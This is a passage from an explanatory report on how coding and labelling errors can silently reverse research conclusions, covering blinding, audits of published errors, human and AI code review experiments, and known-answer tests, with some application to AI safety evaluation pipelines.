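KTeV, an experiment on particles called kaons, also hid the sign. Its program reported s × x + C, where x was the real estimate, C was a secret number and s was either +1 or −1, also secret. Suppose x is 3 and C is 10. The program reports 13 if s is +1 and 7 if s is −1. If a correction raises x to 4, the report moves to 14 or 6. The physicists can see that the correction changed the estimate, but they can't tell whether it moved closer to the answer they expect.

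An AI team could do something similar by having a colleague randomly relabel two models A and B and withhold the key until the code is final. Drug companies already do much the same. *Addressing researcher fraud* (2024) explains that in a well-run trial, a second programmer validates the analysis programs and the company locks the database before anyone learns which patients got the drug. This makes it very difficult to correct only the inconvenient errors.

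*Experimental Design and Data Analysis Issues Contribute to Inconsistent Results* describes a small demonstration of why hiding the labels matters. One experimenter measured nerve connections in normal mice and in mice with a mutation that causes a form of motor neurone disease. Without knowing which mice were which, the experimenter found no significant difference. When the same person measured the same slices with the labels visible, the connections appeared about 20% smaller in the mutant mice (p = 0.0017). This involved one person and no software bug, so it is weak evidence of how much blinding would help with code. MacCoun and Perlmutter themselves want researchers to test how well the various methods work.

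Blinding requires a second person to hold the key and, according to *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016), usually takes longer. It can also make errors harder to find. KTeV had to reveal the sign early so that its physicists could fully assess their uncertainties, and Golub takes this as evidence that blinding can go too far. Golub also cites a physicist whose team missed a particle decay that was visible in the data from the first day. But the team had been concentrating on background noise because an earlier experiment had put the decay's rate at least a hundred times lower, so the example illustrates the danger of trusting expectations as much as that of blinding.

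A more basic problem is that blinding hides surprising results, which can alert researchers to bugs. The 2011 thesis *A precision measurement of the muon decay parameter delta* argues that hiding the answer does not impede the work because a result's value contains no information about whether it is correct. But in the worked example, a surprising sign was much more likely to be a bug, so researchers need to be able to act on a surprise after they see the answer. Particle physicists have an unwritten rule against changing anything at that stage unless it would be stupid not to. Klein and Roodman offer a more workable rule, which is to fix what is wrong and tell readers which steps came after the unblinding.

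Blinding also doesn't find bugs by itself. The physicist with the secret number finished the analysis, got permission to see the answer and found that it agreed with expectations. A question at the thesis defence then led to the discovery of a sign error, which fortunately changed the result very little. And if the key that identifies models A and B has the two swapped, even a flawless blind analysis will reach a reversed conclusion.

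However, a well-designed blind can expose a sign error. Ayres, Ban and colleagues (2021), in *Data blinding for the nEDM experiment at PSI*, describe a search for a slight separation of electric charge inside the neutron. Every earlier search had found a value compatible with zero, and a sign error has no visible effect when the answer is zero. To blind their data, the team reclassified a few of the roughly 15,000 neutrons in each measurement, which created a false signal with a definite sign. When they tested an early version of their analysis on data with a known false signal, the sign revealed a mistake in the code. Many AI safety tests also expect an answer near zero, so the same method could be useful there.

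Blinding works least well when researchers read transcripts, which is one of the best ways to find a faulty grader. Klein and Roodman doubt that any blind method works when people inspect events one by one, and anyone who reads a model's answers will soon see how it behaves. A team could read some of the transcripts openly to debug the grader and keep the scores for the rest hidden until the code is final.

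## Audits of how common such errors are

Several groups have audited published research for errors, but none of the audits below measures how often an error reverses a conclusion. The closest figure comes from economics and political science, where researchers found non-trivial coding errors in about a quarter of the papers they checked. That figure does not separate harmless errors from serious ones.

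### Retracted medical papers

In *The Epidemiology of Errors in Data Capture, Management, and Analysis*, Baldridge, Bellinger and colleagues studied why journals retracted medical papers published between January 2011 and January 2020. They started with 21,252 records in the Retraction Watch Database and excluded gross misconduct and unrelated subjects, which left 884 retraction notices. Two people read each notice and decided whether something had gone wrong in acquiring the data, such as a contaminated sample, or in preparing and analysing it, such as a miscoded variable.

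The team found problems with acquiring data in 367 notices (42%) and problems with preparing or analysing it in 248 (28%); 31 notices had both. Another 294 gave other reasons or were too vague to classify. The two readers disagreed about 281 notices, nearly a third, and the team settled these by discussion. These counts depend on the wording of the notices, which is often evasive.

The 28% is a share of retractions, so it doesn't measure how many published papers contain such errors or how often the errors reverse a finding. Baldridge and colleagues remark that a variable with two values is easy to miscode and that doing so may reverse a finding, but they quote examples without counting them. In a study of a gene and liver cancer, the researchers had switched patients and controls and reported the opposite of what they had found. In a study of rats given MDMA (ecstasy), the researchers had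 missed that their values were inverted, which reversed the direction of the changes in individual genes.

Another notice describes a bug more likely to hide a result than reverse it. Someone working on data from a heart trial accidentally ran the anonymization code twice. The first run assigned the right identifiers and passed its quality checks, but the second replaced them with random ones. This matched blood samples to patients at random, which tends to erase any real link between the two.

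Sorting the 248 notices by whether the error reversed the conclusion would be fairly quick and seems worth doing. The result would probably overstate how often coding errors cause reversals, though, because a journal is more likely to retract a reversed finding than one that shrinks a little. The notices are also short, with a median of 109 words, so many wouldn't show whether the conclusion reversed.

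### Economics and political science

Economist Abel Brodeur's Institute for Replication organizes teams of researchers to check other people's papers. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur et al., 2026) covers the first 110 papers, all published in 2022 and 2023 in 12 leading journals that require authors to share their data and code. The teams spent an average of 13 working days on each paper, though this varied a lot.

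The teams could reproduce the published results 85% of the time when they had the original files. This suggests good record-keeping, but it isn't evidence against interpretation bugs. The COPD hospital trial could have passed this test with its conclusion reversed, because rerunning the same program would have swapped the groups again.

The teams also read the code. *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability*, an earlier version of the paper, reported coding errors in about 25% of the studies, not counting minor problems such as missing software packages. The true share could well be higher, because only about 30% of the papers came with both the raw data and the code that cleaned it. For the rest, the teams could not see mistakes made during cleaning, which is when recoding usually happens.

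The 110 papers aren't a random sample. Most teams chose a paper from a shortlist, which might have favoured papers with doubtful results, but only 3.6% gave doubts about the main result as a reason. Brodeur and colleagues think the sample is more likely to make the two fields look better than they are, since many journals don't enforce data sharing.

In 7.44% of the reanalyses, the estimate had the opposite sign from the original. But the teams got these estimates by changing the method, for instance by adding control variables or dropping outliers, and not only by fixing bugs. A change of sign can therefore mean that two defensible methods gave different results. When the original estimate is close to zero, even a small change can reverse its sign. Each paper also contributed many estimates, so 7.44% is not a share of papers.

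A larger project called SCORE did begin with a random sample. In *Investigating the Reproducibility of the Social and Behavioural Sciences*, Gay, Miske and colleagues (2026) drew 600 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 62 journals. They could get or reconstruct the data for only 182 and checked 143 of those. They reproduced 53.6% of the 143 precisely and 73.5% at least approximately. About 38 papers failed, which is 27% of those checked and 6% of the original 600, though the failure rate among the 457 unchecked papers is unknown.

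The New York Times (2026) reported that when a team used the original code, about 9% of results came out completely different and another 14% only roughly matched. When team members had to write the code themselves, they got exactly the same result less than half the time. Writing new code is more likely to expose a misread variable, but results can also differ because of other problems, such as a missing step in the paper's description or a mistake by the person checking.

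SCORE's definition of an approximate match allowed effects to differ from the original by up to 15% and p-values by up to 0.05. The p-value criterion would not catch a label swap, which leaves the p-value unchanged.

### Machine-learning papers

An audit that defines problems broadly can find one in almost every paper. In *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction*, Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues (2026) examined research that uses machine learning to predict which parts of a program contain bugs. They estimated that about 1,585 such experiments were published between 2019 and 2023, and randomly sampled 101. They checked each paper for nine issues, five in how the experiment was designed and run and four in how it was reported. They found 427 issues, with a median of four per paper, and only one paper had none.

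Some of these issues are serious. If researchers never test a model on data it wasn't trained on, its score may be a poor guide to how it would perform in practice. But a paper that omits important details may still be correct, and the audit didn't establish how many results would change if the issues were fixed.

An earlier audit by some of the same researchers used a narrower test and found demonstrable errors in 22 of 49 papers. Destefanis and colleagues also cite an audit by Fazekas and Kovács, who found inconsistent results in about 30 of 100 highly cited papers, mainly on medical images. Both audits relied on the fact that different measures of a classifier's performance constrain one another. Suppose 20 of 100 files contain bugs, and a model flags 20 files, 15 of them correctly. It has caught 75% of the buggy files, and 75% of its warnings are right. Its overall accuracy must be 90%,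 because it raised five false alarms and missed five buggy files, so a paper that reports 95% alongside those figures contains an error.

This test is fairly conclusive and takes little work, since the auditor needs only the published numbers, but it can't detect a label swap. If the code exchanges "buggy" and "clean" throughout, the share of "buggy" files caught becomes 75 of 80, or 94%. The share of correct warnings is also 94% and the accuracy is still 90%, so the numbers are consistent with each other. However, they now describe how well the model recognizes clean files, which makes it look much better at finding bugs than it is.

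Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined data leakage across 17 fields. Leakage happens when information from the test data gets into the training data, for example because scans of the same patient appear in both. The model then gets credit for remembering answers, so leakage nearly always makes it look better than it is. In safety work, leakage would tend to exaggerate how well a monitor catches dangerous outputs. According to Destefanis and colleagues, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that complex models often fail to beat simple ones such as logistic regression once the leakage is corrected. Losing that advantage is a big change to a conclusion but not a reversal. Their survey covers papers in which somebody had already found leakage, so it shows that the problem is widespread but can't give the share of all papers affected.

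In 2025, another group used OpenAI's GPT-5 to look for mistakes in papers from leading AI conferences and journals. They counted only objective mistakes, such as errors in formulas, calculations and tables. The average number flagged per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Human experts reviewed 316 of the flagged mistakes and confirmed 263 (83% precision). If the same share holds for the 2025 NeurIPS papers, about 4.9 of the 5.9 were real.

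Precision doesn't measure the errors the model missed, so the true number could be higher. The rise since 2021 may partly reflect longer papers, which have more places to make a mistake. Most of the mistakes were minor, but some could affect how readers interpret the results. The group checked papers rather than the code behind them, so they would usually miss a swap that happened before anyone wrote down a number.

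### Soergel's estimate

The computational biologist David Soergel estimated how many errors to expect in papers, rather than searching for them, and concluded that a mid-sized bioinformatics analysis almost certainly contains an error that changes its output.

An estimate of this kind can be rebuilt as a multiplication:

N = L × u × d × q

Here L is the number of lines of code the analysis relies on, including other people's software, and u is the share of those lines that actually run. The number of errors per line is d, and q is the chance that an error changes the output without anyone noticing. N is the expected number of such errors. If errors occur independently, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−N).

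For illustration, suppose an analysis relies on 100,000 lines of code, of which 20% run, with five errors per 1,000 lines. The code that runs then contains 100 errors. If each has a 5% chance of changing the output unnoticed, the expected number that do so, N, is 5, and the chance of at least one is 99.3%.

Halving any of the four inputs halves N. A programmer can count the lines and measure how many run, and software engineers have some data on errors per line, but q is mostly a guess.

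| Chance that an error changes the output unnoticed (q) | Expected number (N) | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 99.3% |
| 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 1% |

There is reason to suspect that q is fairly low. Users are most likely to find and fix errors that affect ordinary uses of a program, so the errors that remain are probably concentrated in unusual cases. New code written for a single study hasn't been through this process, so it would be better to give it separate values of d and q than to average it with old, heavily used libraries.

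The economics audit provides a comparison. If 25% of analyses contain at least one error that matters, N is about 0.29, and with 100 errors in the running code, q would be about 0.3%, 17 times lower than the 5% in the example. The comparison is rough because Brodeur's teams mostly examined the authors' own scripts and surely missed some errors. They also left out trivial problems, while a calculation like Soergel's counts an error that changes only the sixth decimal place.

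Estimating how many analyses reach reversed conclusions also requires the share of output-changing errors that reverse the main finding. If this share were 1%, the five errors in the first example would include an average of 0.05 that reverse the finding, so about 5% of analyses would have a reversed conclusion. If it were 0.1%, the figure would be 0.5%. None of the audits provides this share. Soergel's conclusion is therefore a good argument for checking software, but it gives little idea of how many published findings are reversed.

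### Errors that leave the conclusion standing

A study can contain errors and still be right, as a recent correction shows. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) found that talking to a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%. In June 2026, *Science* published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which explained that the paper and the analysis code had applied different rules for screening participants. A mistake in merging code had also added extra rows to the public dataset.

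The researchers reported the problems to the journal themselves and said the corrected results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and approximate size. They released the corrected data in September 2026. The screened samples now contain 748 people in the first study and 1,346 in the second, and the reduction in belief is still about 20%.

Outside evidence is useful because authors have an interest in saying that their conclusions survive. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the paper's results in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). Because those experiments used new participants, extra rows in the original dataset can't explain their results.

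*Errors in the implementation, analysis, and reporting of randomization* (Vorland, Brown and colleagues, 2021) recounts how an analysis of more than 5,000 trials flagged PREDIMED, a trial of the Mediterranean diet, because of its participants' characteristics at the start. The trial's researchers then discovered that they had put some people in the same group as a relative instead of assigning them at random, and that one site had assigned whole clinics instead of individuals. They retracted the paper and reanalysed the data. The main finding on heart disease held, though they softened their causal claims. Some secondary findings held up less well. For example, the reanalysis altered the statistical significance of changes in weight and waist size in the olive oil group.

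The conclusions of both studies held mainly because the errors affected a limited part of the data. If 5% of the rows in a dataset are junk and show no change on average, a true reduction of 20% will appear as 19%. A large effect protects a conclusion against this sort of error, but if the labels are swapped, it makes the wrong conclusion look more certain.

These cases are good evidence that a paper can contain an error and still reach the right conclusion. They are weaker evidence about interpretation bugs, because PREDIMED's main fault wasn't in its code, and two well-known studies can't establish how often conclusions still hold after an error is corrected.

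### What it would take to measure reversals

A study of how common these errors are would need a random sample of papers. Before reanalysing the data, the researchers would write down each paper's main claim and its direction, so that nobody could later choose whichever claim had flipped. They would also need the original records, such as questionnaires, randomization lists or, for AI studies, the full transcripts. In the German school study, only the paper forms could reveal the error.

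The checkers would rebuild each result from those records without looking at the original code, then compare the two versions to find out why they differed. They should fix the bugs first and keep the original method unchanged. Otherwise a reversal caused by a different choice of control variables would be counted with one caused by a swapped column. They would have to report papers without available records separately, because leaving them out could make the rate look higher or lower than it is.

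The researchers would also have to estimate how many reversals they missed. They could swap the labels in copies of some datasets and count how many swaps the checkers find. If the checkers find half, and real reversals are about as hard to find as planted ones, the true rate is roughly double the observed rate.

The biggest obstacle is probably the amount of work. If 1% of papers have reversed conclusions, a sample of 110 has about a one in three chance of containing none. Estimating a rate of 1% to within half a percentage point, with 95% confidence, requires checking about 1,500 papers. Brodeur's teams needed 13 days per paper, so checking that many would take nearly 20,000 days, and those teams usually didn't have to go back to the raw records.

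## Experiments on code review by people and by AI

Reviewers miss many of the errors in a program, even when they know it contains some. Researchers measure this by giving people or AI models material with known errors and counting how many they catch. In two well-known experiments, people working alone caught roughly half to two thirds of the errors. The best AI systems of 2026 do better on some tasks, but those tasks don't include the kind of bug that reversed the COPD trial's conclusion, where the faulty line looked correct.

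### People reading code

In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (1985), Basili and Selby asked 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students to look for 34 faults in four short programs. Most of the faults were real mistakes by the original programmers, and the researchers planted the rest. Each person examined three of the programs, using a different method on each. In code reading, they worked out what each part of the program did without running it, then compared this with a written specification. In functional testing, they ran the program on inputs chosen from the specification. In structural testing, they chose inputs that would make every line run.

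The professionals found 1.24 more faults per program by reading than by testing (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 1.75). They also found more faults per hour by reading, although most were more used to functional testing. In one group of students, reading and functional testing did equally well and both beat structural testing, while in the other group the three methods did about the same.

Testers also reported only about 70% of the faults that their own runs had made visible in the output.

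In *Evolving and Packaging Reading Technologies*, a later account of this research, Basili (1997) recalls that the code readers correctly thought they had found about half the faults, while the functional testers wrongly thought they had found nearly all of them. Over 90% of the participants still believed that functional testing had worked best. A reviewer's confidence that a program has no faults may therefore be poor evidence, especially if the reviewer ran it without reading the code.

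Experiments with spreadsheets give similar results. Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, planted eight errors in a spreadsheet and gave it to 60 undergraduates. Working alone, they caught 63% of the errors and overestimated how well they had done. They then met in groups of three and caught 83% by pooling what they had already found. No group discovered a new error, and one group left out an error that a member had caught earlier.

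If every student had independently had a 63% chance of catching each error, three students together would have caught about 95% of the errors (1 − 0.37³). The lower figure suggests that some errors were hard for nearly everyone to catch, so adding reviewers helps less than this calculation implies.

Reviewers in both experiments had a better chance of finding the faults than they would have with many interpretation bugs. Basili and Selby gave them a specification to compare the program with, and excluded faults in the specification itself. An analyst with a wrong codebook has no correct specification to check against. The faults in their study most like interpretation bugs were interface faults, where one part of a program makes a wrong assumption about something outside it. Reading the code caught more of these than either kind of testing, which is mildly encouraging because misreading a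 data file is also a wrong assumption about something outside the program.

### A trial on real analysis code

The best experiment on research code is a randomised trial that Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) ran at events during 2024 and reported in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*. They assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave each team a published social science paper with its data and code. The organisers already knew of coding errors in papers used at each event but had not made them public. The teams had seven hours to reproduce selected results, look for errors and suggest further checks.

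Some teams worked without AI, and others could use ChatGPT however they liked. In the AI-led teams, people had to pass everything through ChatGPT and were not supposed to look at the paper, code or data themselves.

| | People alone | People with ChatGPT | ChatGPT leading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
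| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

Major errors were those that could in theory affect the paper's claims, such as a mistake in the outcome variable. People alone found more than twice as many of these as people with ChatGPT (p = 0.006). The differences in minor errors could easily be due to chance. The researchers found no evidence that the AI teams raised more false alarms, so ChatGPT's main weakness was missing errors. The results are counts per team, so they don't show what share of the errors each team missed.

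People with ChatGPT may have relied on it too much, although the trial can't establish this. Basili describes something similar at a NASA software laboratory that made code reading part of its routine after his experiment. To his surprise, this barely reduced defects. He suspected that programmers read carelessly because they expected later testing to catch whatever they missed. In a follow-up experiment, people read more effectively when they knew they could not test afterwards. A researcher who expects an AI tool to catch mistakes might become careless in the same way.

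People had no clear advantage in finding errors made while preparing data, such as bad recoding. Teams without AI found about as many of these as teams with ChatGPT (p = 0.99), and their lead over the AI-led teams could be due to chance (p = 0.17). The researchers had not planned this comparison, and the numbers are small. People were better than the AI-led teams at finding transcription errors, such as a paper that prints −0.034 where the code produces 0.034.

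The AI results are old, because the teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The 37% reproduction rate in particular looks out of date, given newer work such as *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026). *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) treats CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce published results from the original code, as too easy for current models. But a model can reproduce a result without noticing that it is wrong, so tests of whether models can find errors are more relevant.

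### AI models reading papers

Recall is the share of the known errors that a system finds, and precision is the share of its warnings that are right. Both matter in these tests because a system that flags every line has perfect recall but is useless.

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested ten AI models on 83 papers containing 91 errors that the papers' own authors had acknowledged. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors with a precision of 6.1%, which means it raised about 15 other warnings for each error it found. Some of those warnings may have been justified, because the scoring treated any mistake outside the 91 as a false alarm. Son and colleagues thought this was very unlikely to matter, but experts later confirmed most of the mistakes that GPT-5 flagged in AI papers.

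Newer models have beaten the 2025 scores, at least in mathematics. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on the 29 errors in equations and proofs from the collection's mathematics and computer science papers. A single pass by Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them (55.2%). Google's tool divides a paper into parts, has the model study the harder parts for longer, and then combines and checks the reports. It found 26 (89.7%).

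A comparison with o3's 21.1% overstates the improvement, because that figure covers the whole collection, including duplicated images, none of which o3 found. On equations and proofs alone, o3 had already found 62.6% of the errors when it got four attempts. Jayaram and colleagues also used a more lenient grader, which accepted any description logically equivalent to the known error.

They don't give a precision for this test, but they surveyed authors who had tried the tool on their own papers before submitting them to one of two conferences. Over 90% of those who replied called the feedback mostly or very helpful, but only 56% at one conference and 65% at the other said it was mostly or entirely factual. An author who knows the paper well can quickly dismiss a false objection, but an outside reviewer may need hours.

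The tool also found inequalities that pointed the wrong way, an error similar to a reversed sign. But a reader can often catch a wrong inequality from the surrounding argument. Son and colleagues excluded errors that can be detected only by checking outside data or code, so neither set of scores covers a swap that happened before anyone wrote the paper.

### AI models comparing code with a paper

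Other tests give the model both the paper and the code. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collects 92 real mismatches between the two that other researchers reported while reusing or reproducing the work. In one example, the paper describes a way of adjusting a network's layers, but the code first squeezes the adjustments into the range from 0 to 1. The dataset also includes 543 mismatches that GPT-5 planted in other projects.

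The best models found 46.7% of the real mismatches. GPT-5 found 70% of the planted ones, but it may have had an advantage because it had written them. When the researchers checked the models' warnings that matched nothing on their list, precision was 94% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 86% for GPT-5 and 67% for a smaller open model.

Baumgärtner and Gurevych then gave the models only the code, without the paper. Recall on the real mismatches fell by about half. It might have fallen further if the models hadn't had access to summaries in the code's documentation or memorized some of the papers during training.

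*Dude* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has since raised the score on the same 92 mismatches. GPT-5.4 alone found 54 of them (58.7%), with a precision of 91.5%. The paper's system of several cooperating agents found 74 (80.4%), with a precision of 93.7%. Some agents list the claims in the paper and look for each one in the code, while others list the important steps in the code and look for them in the paper. Searching in both directions helps because a model that starts from the paper can easily overlook a step the paper never mentions.

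A simpler version with several agents had 75% recall but only 74% precision, partly because it flagged trivial code details. The final system filters these out and makes the agents return to the paper when they have read too much into a vague sentence. The two studies used different AI judges, so some of the rise from 46.7% may come from the grading.

AI can also find errors in tests that experts have missed. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes a system that compares all of a test's files with one another. In ScienceAgentBench, which tests AI agents on scientific work, the system found 12 defects that several rounds of manual checking had missed. The test's creators confirmed all 12. The system's detection rate is unknown because nobody knows how many defects remain.

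Samsonau's scicode-lint checks Python code for only 66 known kinds of mistake, asking a small language model one question about each. On 148 bugs planted in short, AI-written programs, it had a recall of 85% and a precision of 58%. On notebooks that people had labelled, it found every case of one kind of data leakage with a precision of 65%, but only 18% of the cases of a second kind and none of a third. On code from published papers that Samsonau held out for a final test, its precision was 54%. In an earlier set of papers, only 24% of the warnings it classed as critical were right.

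| Task | System | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in published papers (2025, superseded for proofs) | o3 | 21.1% | 6.1% |
| Errors in proofs and equations (2026) | Google's Paper Assistant Tool | 89.7% | Not given |
| Mismatches between paper and code (January 2026, superseded) | Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini | 46.7% | Not given |
| Mismatches between paper and code (September 2026) | Dude with GPT-5.4 | 80.4% | 93.7% |
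| Bugs planted in short scientific programs (2026) | scicode-lint | 85.1% | 58.0% |

### Why review misses interpretation bugs

In the invented trial from the first section, the faulty line was `treated = arm - 1`. The line is valid code and would be correct if arm 2 were the treatment. Only the codebook shows that it isn't, so a reviewer without the codebook can understand every line of the program and still have no reason to object.

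A unit test runs one piece of code and compares its output with what the programmer expects. An analyst who mistakenly believes that arm 2 is the treatment will write a test requiring arm 1 to become 0 and arm 2 to become 1, and the faulty code will pass. An AI model that writes the test after reading the code may well make the same assumption.

No general rule can replace the missing codebook. In programming, a rule for deciding whether an output is right is called an oracle. One of the few oracles that work for many programs is to compare the results of running the same operation on two kinds of processor. This check would have missed 96% of the silent bugs that Zhang and colleagues found in PyTorch. It would also miss the swapped arm, because both processors would subtract 1 correctly.

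Comparing the code with the paper is better, but often not enough to find a swapped label. A paper on a trial normally names the treatments without saying which one the data file codes as 1, so a model could compare every sentence with every line of code and find no conflict. Baumgärtner and Gurevych also left ordinary bugs out of their collection, and scicode-lint looks at one file at a time. High scores on these tests are good evidence that AI can find many errors cheaply, but weak evidence that it can find a swapped label.

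Recall fell when models lost access to the paper, which suggests that reviewers, human or AI, need the document that defines the codes, such as the codebook, the blank questionnaire, the randomisation list or the instructions to the grader.

### Review steps that reach the fault

One useful step is to tabulate the old codes against the new ones, with the meanings of the old codes copied from the codebook. In the invented trial, the table would look like this.

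| | treated = 0 | treated = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 (treatment) | 100 | 0 |
| Arm 2 (usual care) | 0 | 100 |

The mistake is visible in the words in brackets. In the study of illness and divorce, a similar table would have shown the people who left the survey in the "divorced" column.

Researchers can also store names instead of numbers. If the column contains "treatment" and "usual care", subtracting 1 stops the program with an error instead of silently giving a wrong result. A grader for AI outputs can likewise return "harmful", "safe" or "unreadable" instead of yes, no or a blank. Names don't help if somebody attaches them to the wrong codes, as happened in the German school study.

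A reviewer can also check the data against a fact about the sample that differs between the groups and that the reviewer knows from a source other than the file. In the COPD trial, only the programme group should have had sessions with the specially trained nurses. In a political survey, supporters of a conservative party should score as conservative. In an AI study, a researcher can give the grader a few plainly dangerous answers and see how it labels them. (Planted effects extend this idea to a whole analysis.) Writing down the expected answer first helps, because people are good at explaining a surprising one afterwards.

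The most reliable step is for the reviewer to trace a few records from each group back to the patients' original forms and check that the final data agree. If the groups are completely swapped, one record is enough to show it. If an error affects a share s of the records, the chance of catching it with n random records is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. In the vaping trial, if each of the two affected arms had 400 people, ten random records from those arms would have a 96% chance of including at least one of the 218 that were swapped. For an error in 1% of records, a 95% chance of catching it would require about 300 records.

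For an AI study, tracing means reading exactly what the model and the grader received, along with the full original transcript. The sample should include many answers that the grader labeled safe, because any harmful answers it missed will be among them.

The table below applies these steps to four known cases. None of the experiments above tested the steps, so the entries are judgements based on how each error arose.

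| | COPD programme | German schoolchildren | Illness and divorce | Shortened stories in the RLHF study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabulate old codes against new | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Store names instead of numbers | Yes | No | Perhaps | No |
| Check a known fact | Yes | Perhaps | Yes | Yes |
| Trace records to their source | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With the shortened stories, the length was known, so anyone who printed the model's input would have seen that most of the passage was missing.

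### Whether research code is worth reviewing

Samsonau notes that scientists write most research code themselves and rarely have access to expert reviewers. Many scientists would object that careful review takes too much effort for a script that may run only a few times.

The objection is reasonable if review means checking everything. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues cite an average cost of $365 to reproduce one study in leading economics journals, and about $750 per article for the American Economic Association's checks. If 1% of papers had reversed conclusions and checks at these prices caught every one, each reversal found would cost $36,500 to $75,000. The real cost would be higher, because rerunning the code doesn't expose a label swap. This could still be good value for a trial that hospitals will act on, but it is hard to justify for an exploratory paper that few people will use.

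Some evidence from NASA suggests that code review can save more time than it takes. Basili reports that programmers on one project spent about half their coding time reading code, instead of the usual 10%, and were not allowed to test the code themselves. Productivity rose by about 30%, mainly because they spent less time fixing mistakes. Later projects had mixed results, and a larger one, done by a contractor, seemed less successful. NASA also had to keep using its software, whereas the author of a research script may never open it again. When the script is wrong, much of the harm falls on patients or other researchers, so the author has less reason to have it reviewed.

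Automatic checks take less work. Scicode-lint takes 1 to 2.5 minutes per file on a single graphics card. In Samsonau's final test it gave 74 warnings for 45 files, fewer than two per file, so a person could read them all even though nearly half were wrong or doubtful.

The steps for catching interpretation bugs are also quick enough for a small project. Tabulating old codes against new ones takes one command, and tracing 20 records at five minutes each takes less than two hours if the original forms are at hand. If time is short, the reviewer should start with the lines that define the groups and the outcome, because a mistake there affects every result that follows.

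## Tests on data with a known answer

A researcher can check an entire analysis by running it on invented data with the right answer built in. This known-answer test shows whether the final number has the right sign and size, without anyone having to read the code.

### Planting an effect

Suppose the invented trial from the first section also measures quality of life, on a scale where higher is better. It has 100 patients in arm 1 (the treatment) and 100 in arm 2 (usual care). The researcher writes down an effect to build into a test file, say +2 points for the treatment. They make the file in the same format as the real one, with a score of 52 for everyone in arm 1 and 50 for everyone in arm 2. They run the whole analysis on this file and compare the result with +2.

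The trial's faulty recoding gives treated patients a 0 and the others a 1, so the software returns 50 − 52, or −2. The size is right but the sign is wrong, so something has reversed either the groups or the scale.

Other wrong answers suggest other bugs. A result of 0 could mean that the code sorted the scores without sorting the patients, so that patients were given each other's scores. The analysis would return +1 if a quarter of each group had been swapped into the other, since the groups would then average 51.5 and 50.5.

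Adding realistic variation tests more of the code. If scores have a standard deviation of 5, the standard error of the difference is about 0.7, and a correct analysis will usually return a difference between 0.6 and 3.4. A result near −2 would still stand out. The planted effect must not be zero, because a reversed sign would then be invisible, as in the neutron experiment.

### Where the planted data must enter

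The planted data must enter the analysis before the step that may be faulty. Many simulations add it too late, because a tidy table ready for the final calculation is easier to generate than realistic raw records.

| How the researcher plants the +2 | Result | Does the test find the bug? |
|---|---|---|
| In arm 1 of the raw file, following the codebook | −2 | Yes |
| In a ready-made "treated" column, after the recoding | +2 | No |
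| In arm 2 of the raw file, in the mistaken belief that 2 is the treatment | +2 | No |

Whoever makes the file in the last row may share the analyst's mistake, as can happen with a unit test. It is better for someone other than the analyst to make the file from the codebook, without looking at the code.

No software test would have caught the error in the German school study, where the codes printed on the paper forms differed from the labels in the data file. Simulated data would have skipped the transfer from paper to file, where the error occurred. To catch it, the researchers would have had to fill in a few questionnaires for invented boys and girls, give them to the person entering the data, and check which sex was recorded in the file.

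In an AI study, a raw transcript is the equivalent of a blank questionnaire. Suppose a researcher writes 100 transcripts, 20 of them with harmful answers, and 15 of those 20 answers open with a long warning. A pipeline that passes only the first 200 words to the grader will report 5% harmful answers instead of 20%. If the researcher feeds the transcripts in after the shortening step, the pipeline will report 20% and the test will miss the bug. In the RLHF study with the shortened stories, a few planted questions about events that occur only on the last page could have exposed the problem.

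### Controls and shuffled labels

A positive control is an effect the researcher already knows exists, so the analysis should find it. A planted effect is an artificial positive control. Real positive controls can catch errors that simulated data can't, because they have been through the same forms and data entry as the rest of the data. For example, a lung study should find that smokers have weaker lungs than people who never smoked. A well-established sex difference served as an accidental positive control for the German researchers when it came out backwards in their second analysis.

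A negative control is a case where the analysis should find nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a famous example. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found parts of its brain that seemed to respond, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. With 1,000 locations and a threshold of p < 0.05, about 50 would appear to respond by chance.

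Researchers can make a negative control from their own data by shuffling the labels and rerunning the analysis. Shuffling breaks any link between the labels and the rest of the data, so a classifier choosing between two equally common labels should be right about 50% of the time.

If a classifier does much better than chance on shuffled labels, the likely cause is leakage. Suppose 30% of the test answers are also in the training data, and the classifier memorises everything it trains on. After shuffling, it gets that 30% right because it has memorised their false labels, and it guesses half of the other 70% correctly. Its accuracy is therefore 65%, rather than the 50% expected from guessing. Shuffling reveals the leak only if each duplicated answer has the same false label in both places. If the two copies are labelled separately, memorising one label doesn't help predict the other, and the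 leak stays hidden.

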